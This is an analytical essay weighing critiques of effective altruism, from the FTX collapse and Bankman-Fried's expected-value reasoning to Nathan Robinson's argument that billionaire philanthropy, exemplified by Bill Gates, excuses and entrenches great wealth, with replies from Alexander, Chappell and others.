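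Some critics think the movement's ideas encouraged the fraud. A person who tries to do as much good as possible, and believes money can do enormous good, has a reason to take big risks with other people's money. Posner (2023), in *The strange case of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, describes earning to give as taking EA's principles "to extremes". The best evidence comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and testified against Bankman-Fried. She said he had told her that he was a utilitarian and that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit into that framework. She also said he had told her he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. A maximiser has to accept that bet every time, but after ten flips the world would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still existing.

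Defenders reply that EA's leaders had told people not to do this. After the collapse, MacAskill pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future*, his book published that August, that reject doing harm to achieve good consequences. 80,000 Hours had also advised against seriously harmful jobs, and Chappell's version of EA allows a rule against doing harm.

The movement's own figures also count against the fraud. The Future Fund didn't spend its whole $160 million on malaria nets, but even if it had, the benefit would have been worth $12.8 billion by 80,000 Hours' estimate of 80 times the money spent. The losses were $11 billion, so the benefit would have been about 1.2 times the harm, while the charity's rough guide for harmful work is about 100 times.

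But nobody plans a fraud expecting it to fail. If Bankman-Fried had put the chance of collapse at 5%, the expected loss would have been $550 million and the ratio about 23. At 1%, the ratio would have been 116, which passes. These percentages are invented, and the calculation ignores the wrong done to customers even if they never lose any money. The result depends on a probability that the fraudster chooses, which is a good reason to have a rule against fraud instead of deciding by calculation. EA's stated norms included such a rule, but a movement that teaches people to trust expected values should expect some of them to use those calculations to justify breaking it.

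It's also unclear how sincere Bankman-Fried was. Days after the collapse, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. If that was true, EA helped his reputation more than it motivated him.

Defenders also point out that professional investors trusted Bankman-Fried with far more money. SoftBank and Tiger Global invested in FTX, and Diehl says that "apparently none of them did any due diligence". This fairly answers the charge that EA's leaders should have detected the theft. Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about it.

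The comparison with investors is a weaker defence of trusting him at all. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former Alameda colleagues had warned MacAskill and other EA leaders about Bankman-Fried's honesty and management as early as 2018, after a dispute in which many of the firm's staff left. Many of those colleagues were effective altruists, so the movement's leaders had better access to them than SoftBank did. Even without knowing about stolen deposits, the leaders had enough reason to stop using him as an example to graduates choosing a career.

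## Does effective altruism's reliance on billionaires help to justify their wealth?

Robinson would object to EA's dependence on very rich donors even if they were all honest, because he thinks their giving helps to excuse fortunes that nobody should have. He never sets this out as a single argument. Its parts are in an essay on billionaires' memoirs, an article on Bill Gates, an interview, and the essay *Defective Altruism*. The argument begins with the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, but *Defective Altruism* mentions neither him nor Gates.

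### Carnegie's bargain

For *How Billionaires See Themselves*, published in Current Affairs, Robinson read books by very rich people, including Richard Branson, Charles Koch and the Walmart founder Sam Walton. None of them admits to getting rich unjustly. They say that money was never their goal, and they describe their donations at length. Robinson compares this to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God allows evil. He writes that the rich need some explanation for having so much, because "the most obvious other option is socialism".

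Robinson finds the model for justifying wealth through philanthropy in Carnegie's *Gospel of Wealth*. Carnegie welcomed great inequality as essential to progress and thought that socialists who attacked it were attacking civilisation. But he thought a rich man had a duty to spend his fortune on the public, as the "trustee and agent for his poorer brethren". Robinson paraphrases this as "it's okay to be a sociopath when you're getting the stuff" as long as you're a saint afterwards.

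Robinson compares the billionaire philanthropist to a feudal lord handing out favours, and says a true benefactor would give up the wealth itself. He also denies that billionaires deserve their fortunes. He argues, for example, that Richard Branson added almost nothing when his record label won a bidding war for Janet Jackson, because her next album was going to be a hit whoever released it. This is the same replaceability reasoning that the graduate student applied to the public defender, but Robinson uses it to deny a rich man credit, which is easier to defend than using it to excuse harm.

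Earning to give looks a lot like Carnegie's bargain, but Carnegie saw no need to subtract the harm he did in making his money from the good he did by giving it away. MacAskill and 80,000 Hours do subtract it, even if they sometimes disagree about how much harm is too much. However, their calculation is for someone choosing a job. Once a donor is a billionaire, the harm is in the past and the only remaining question is where the money should go, so EA separates the making from the giving much as Carnegie did.

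### The good billionaire

Philanthrocapitalism is large-scale giving by business magnates who apply business methods and market assumptions to social problems. Robinson and his co-author Rob Larson chose Bill Gates as their test case for it in Current Affairs' *Humanity Does Not Need Bill Gates* (2021) because they considered him "the best of the bunch". They accept that his foundation has done some excellent work and that many people credit the organisations it funds with saving millions of lives.

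Their evidence that giving repaired Gates's reputation is mostly about timing. He gave his foundation $20.3 billion, 71% of the contributions it had disclosed through 2012, in the 18 months between the start of Microsoft's antitrust trial and the verdict. They also argue that some of the money belonged to the public. Microsoft was keeping $92.9 billion of earnings offshore and would have owed about $29.6 billion in tax if it had brought them to the United States. But Microsoft would have owed that tax, and Gates owned only part of the company.

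Robinson put the conclusion most clearly in *How Bill Gates Makes the World Worse Off* (2022), his Current Affairs interview with Linsey McGoey, a sociologist who wrote an early critical book about the Gates Foundation. He said the Gateses had used the foundation as "proof of a model" in which there is nothing wrong with being a billionaire who gives something back. He added that this model leaves out remedies that would build up the public sector. Gates mocked the Green New Deal for including a jobs guarantee, for example, and defended drug patents during the pandemic. McGoey also accused Gates of saying billionaires should pay more tax without ever truly supporting a concrete proposal to make them do it.

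The article with Larson has a good example of a remedy dropping out of consideration. Gates paid inventors to design a toilet that makes waste safe without sewers, because conventional sewers could cost $10 billion for a typical city. Robinson and Larson reply that sewers already work, and that the real obstacle is Gates's refusal to consider moving that much wealth from rich to poor. They concede that the toilets might do a lot of good if they become cheap enough. A city that can't raise $10 billion this decade would presumably take the toilets, and it could still ask for sewers.

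### From Gates to effective altruism

Robinson says in his 2022 Current Affairs essay that EA's proponents spend a lot of time "debating how rich people should spend their money". He also says EA "reinforces individualism and meritocracy", since those with the most to give away can do the most good.

The philosopher Alice Crary had already drawn the connection to Gates in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), which quotes Peter Singer calling Gates and Warren Buffett "the greatest effective altruists in human history". She argues that EA owes its success mainly to its fit with the economic institutions that cause some of the suffering it treats. Effective altruists rarely ask why some people have so much spare money, and the movement benefits from that wealth. She calls this "moral corruption", while granting that many effective altruists are sincere.

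EA's principles don't support the charge of meritocracy. A strong swimmer can save more drowning children than a weak one without deserving to be strong. Chappell suggests that if billionaires have no right to their fortunes, they may be morally required to donate in the best way possible instead of following their whims. But he also complains that critics of EA help complacent people avoid the thought that wealthy philanthropists "may warrant more esteem than they", which is close to what Robinson accuses the movement of believing.

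Robinson argues that donors gain power nobody voted to give them, that giving makes fortunes look deserved, and that donors shape what the movement believes, though he mostly leaves the last claim to other critics. Each claim needs different evidence.

### Power without votes

Robinson's claim about power has the best evidence. It needs cases where a donor's money changed public policy without the public having much say, and American schools provide one. From 2009 to 2016 the Gates Foundation backed a teacher evaluation programme that cost $575 million across the participating schools, of which Gates contributed $212 million. An assessment commissioned by the foundation found mostly null or negative effects. Robinson and Larson say that the schools themselves paid half a billion dollars. That is too high on these figures, which leave $363 million after Gates's share, although staff time,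 which cost $73 million in one year alone, could make up the difference.

They also describe more than $250 million in Gates grants to journalism, and argue that newsrooms can't report honestly on someone who sends them large cheques. Robinson is less strict about his own magazine, Current Affairs. In a footnote to *Defective Altruism*, he invites effective altruists to prove their sincerity by writing it "large checks", and says he is "only partly" joking.

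Taxpayers help to pay for this influence. In Carver's *State-Sponsored Empire Building* (2020), the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich says that a donor in the top American income tax bracket gets a subsidy of 37%, so a gift of $1 billion costs the Treasury about $370 million. Reich says that charitable deductions cost at least $60 billion a year in total, and that at most a third of charitable giving redistributes anything to the poor. He would replace the deduction with an equal tax credit for everyone, perhaps $1,000. But he doesn't oppose large foundations as such, because he thinks they can take on long experiments that governments and companies won't.

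The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Reich and other critics in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), three years before *Defective Altruism*. He noted that American billionaires gave away about $10 billion a year while the federal government spent $4 trillion, so their philanthropy was "a rounding error". Gates used the same phrase when a journalist asked him about his influence on schools. This isn't a good answer, as the teacher programme shows. Gates's $212 million was tiny next to national education spending, but it committed schools to spending far more of their own money on an idea that failed.

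Alexander's argument is stronger when he considers where the money would otherwise go. He estimates that about 25% of billionaires' giving goes to global health and development, compared with 0.9% of the federal budget. On those figures, $1 billion in gifts includes $250 million for these causes on average. If the Treasury instead collected the $370 million in tax it loses on those gifts, it would spend about $3.3 million of it on them. He adds that a second source of funds protects good work from bad governments. When President Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research in 2001, for instance, billionaires helped to keep the research going.

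Robinson and Larson call the choice between a nimble billionaire and a sluggish government a "false choice", because people could make the public sector work. Alexander answers that donors have to decide what to do with their money now. He compares giving it to the government while trying to improve the government to handing your savings to the Church of Scientology while campaigning to reform it. Alexander is right about the donor's immediate decision, but Robinson is asking who should have the money in the first place.

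EA's own donors also have a better record on democracy than the Gates example suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna helped fund the campaign for a California ballot measure that banned very small cages for farm animals. They used their wealth to influence the result, but voters made the decision.

### Does giving make fortunes look deserved?

Robinson has much less evidence that philanthropy makes the public accept great fortunes. A good test would be to tell some people about a billionaire's fortune and gifts and others only about the fortune, then ask both groups how heavily the government should tax that fortune. Robinson cites no study of that kind. His evidence is about Gates's reputation, and someone can admire Gates and still want to tax him.

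Robinson's own account of public opinion is a problem for him here. He begins the essay on memoirs by reporting that far more people distrust billionaires than admire them, and that an overwhelming majority want the government to take some of their wealth. If philanthropy since Carnegie was supposed to reconcile the public to billionaires, it has mostly failed. (The majority might be even larger without it.)

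A tiny sample of tweets suggests that giving doesn't reliably win praise either. Alexander looked at about 25 popular tweets on each of three large donations. For Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to schools in Newark, 19 were negative and two were positive. Reactions to Jeff Bezos's gift to preschools were also mostly negative, while those to Gates's work on malaria were mostly positive.

Alexander mainly worries that attacks on philanthropy will reduce it without reducing inequality. Zuckerberg was criticized for years over the Newark gift but hardly at all over a $59 million property at Lake Tahoe. Alexander argues that billionaires will buy more yachts if they learn that charity brings bad publicity and yachts don't, so he advises critics to attack the yachts instead. He estimates that the Gates Foundation may have saved ten million lives, so even a small deterrent effect could lead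 to many deaths.

Robinson attacks billionaires' luxuries, mocking Gates's 24 bathrooms and the live camels at the financier Stephen Schwarzman's birthday party, but he also attacks their giving, so Alexander's warning applies to him. Alexander offers no evidence that criticism has reduced anyone's donations. His argument also supports part of Robinson's, since it works only if billionaires give partly for their reputations, as Robinson says Gates does. Gates's burst of giving during the antitrust trial is consistent with both men's views. It suggests that criticizing how someone made a fortune can increase donations, while criticizing the donations themselves might remove the reason to make them.

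Chappell thinks the dispute over inequality is irrelevant to EA's principles. He argues that since billionaires exist, it is better that they spend their money helping people effectively, and that anyone can encourage this while also trying to change the system that made them rich. If their philanthropy did more harm than good, following EA's principles would mean sending the money to the US Treasury instead, though he doubts many critics believe that. Robinson partly agrees, writing with Larson that a useful billionaire is better than a purely selfish one.

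They disagree about whether the two efforts interfere with each other. Chappell is sceptical that EA gives the rich "moral cover", but he says philosophers have no special expertise in settling such empirical questions. He also argues that denouncing EA gives cover to people who don't want to donate.

Suppose again that a tax on the rich would raise $100 billion a year and that 3% of it would reach the global poor. Crary says in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that EA groups came to direct more than $400 million a year. If all of that helped the poor, EA's reliance on billionaires would cancel out the benefit only if it shifted public opinion enough to lower the tax's chance of passing by about 13 percentage points. If 5% of the revenue reached the poor, the figure would be 8 points. Both figures assume, as before, that the rest of the revenue does no good, which favours EA. Either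 would be a very large effect for a movement responsible for only a small part of all billionaire giving.

Robinson has kept returning to the subject. In May 2024 he interviewed the journalist Tim Schwab, whose reporting on Gates he and Larson had relied on, for the podcast episode *The Bill Gates Problem (w/ Tim Schwab)*. In a passage quoted in the Current Affairs podcast notes, Schwab asks why people celebrate Gates's gifts and ignore "the $184 billion that Gates isn't giving away". The podcast has also featured the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns on the case for limiting wealth. In 2025 Gates promised to give away nearly all of his fortune by 2045. If he does, the complaint that he keeps getting richer will no longer apply, but he will also decide how to spend far more money.

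### Do donors shape what the movement believes?

Robinson only hints at this claim, as when he calls EA a "billionaire-funded cult". The philosophers Táíwò and Stein make it directly in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* Writing after FTX collapsed, they argue that by courting rich donors, MacAskill guaranteed that the movement's agenda would stay close to their interests. They point out that in 2021 Open Philanthropy, the main grant-maker for Moskovitz and Tuna's money, gave $80 million for work on risks from advanced AI and only $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation.

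That comparison is between a whole cause and a single charity. Chappell reports that Open Philanthropy gave $350 million through GiveWell in 2022, so its donors were hardly neglecting global health. The comparison also doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. As Torres told Robinson in a Current Affairs conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about the vast number of possible future people in 2003, long before FTX existed. Bankman-Fried got the idea of earning to give from MacAskill.

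Donors could still decide which of the movement's ideas grow. Crary lists about $36 million that the FTX Future Fund committed to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and fellowships and prizes at organisations connected to MacAskill. That is more than a fifth of the $160 million the fund had reported by September 2022. Even if nobody changes their beliefs, people whose views appeal to rich donors can hire more staff. Better evidence would come from comparing what EA organisations recommended before and after they received large gifts, or from checking whether their donors ever fund campaigns to tax people like themselves. Moskovitz and Tuna have funded bail reform, which changes an institution but doesn't threaten their wealth. Chappell sets aside whether a few billionaires distort EA's organisations and culture.

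The movement depended on a few people. Robinson wrote in 2022 that EA apparently had $46 billion in commitments, mostly from "the same few billionaires", and Torres later put the figure at $46.1 billion. Robinson estimated Bankman-Fried's fortune at $22.5 billion, while Táíwò and Stein estimated it at $16 billion. Alexander's figures imply that Moskovitz and Tuna had about $14 billion in 2019. If all three had committed their entire fortunes, they would account for between 65% and 80% of the total. These estimates come from different years, and a fortune isn't the same as a commitment, but they support Robinson's claim that most of the money came from a few billionaires.

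The loss of FTX probably made EA more dependent on its remaining large donors. By the same rough figures, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the commitments would have risen from about 30% to between 47% and 60%.

Money from the AI company Anthropic could change that. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They have personal ties to EA, since one of them, Daniela Amodei, married Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell. But they haven't promised to give the money to EA causes.
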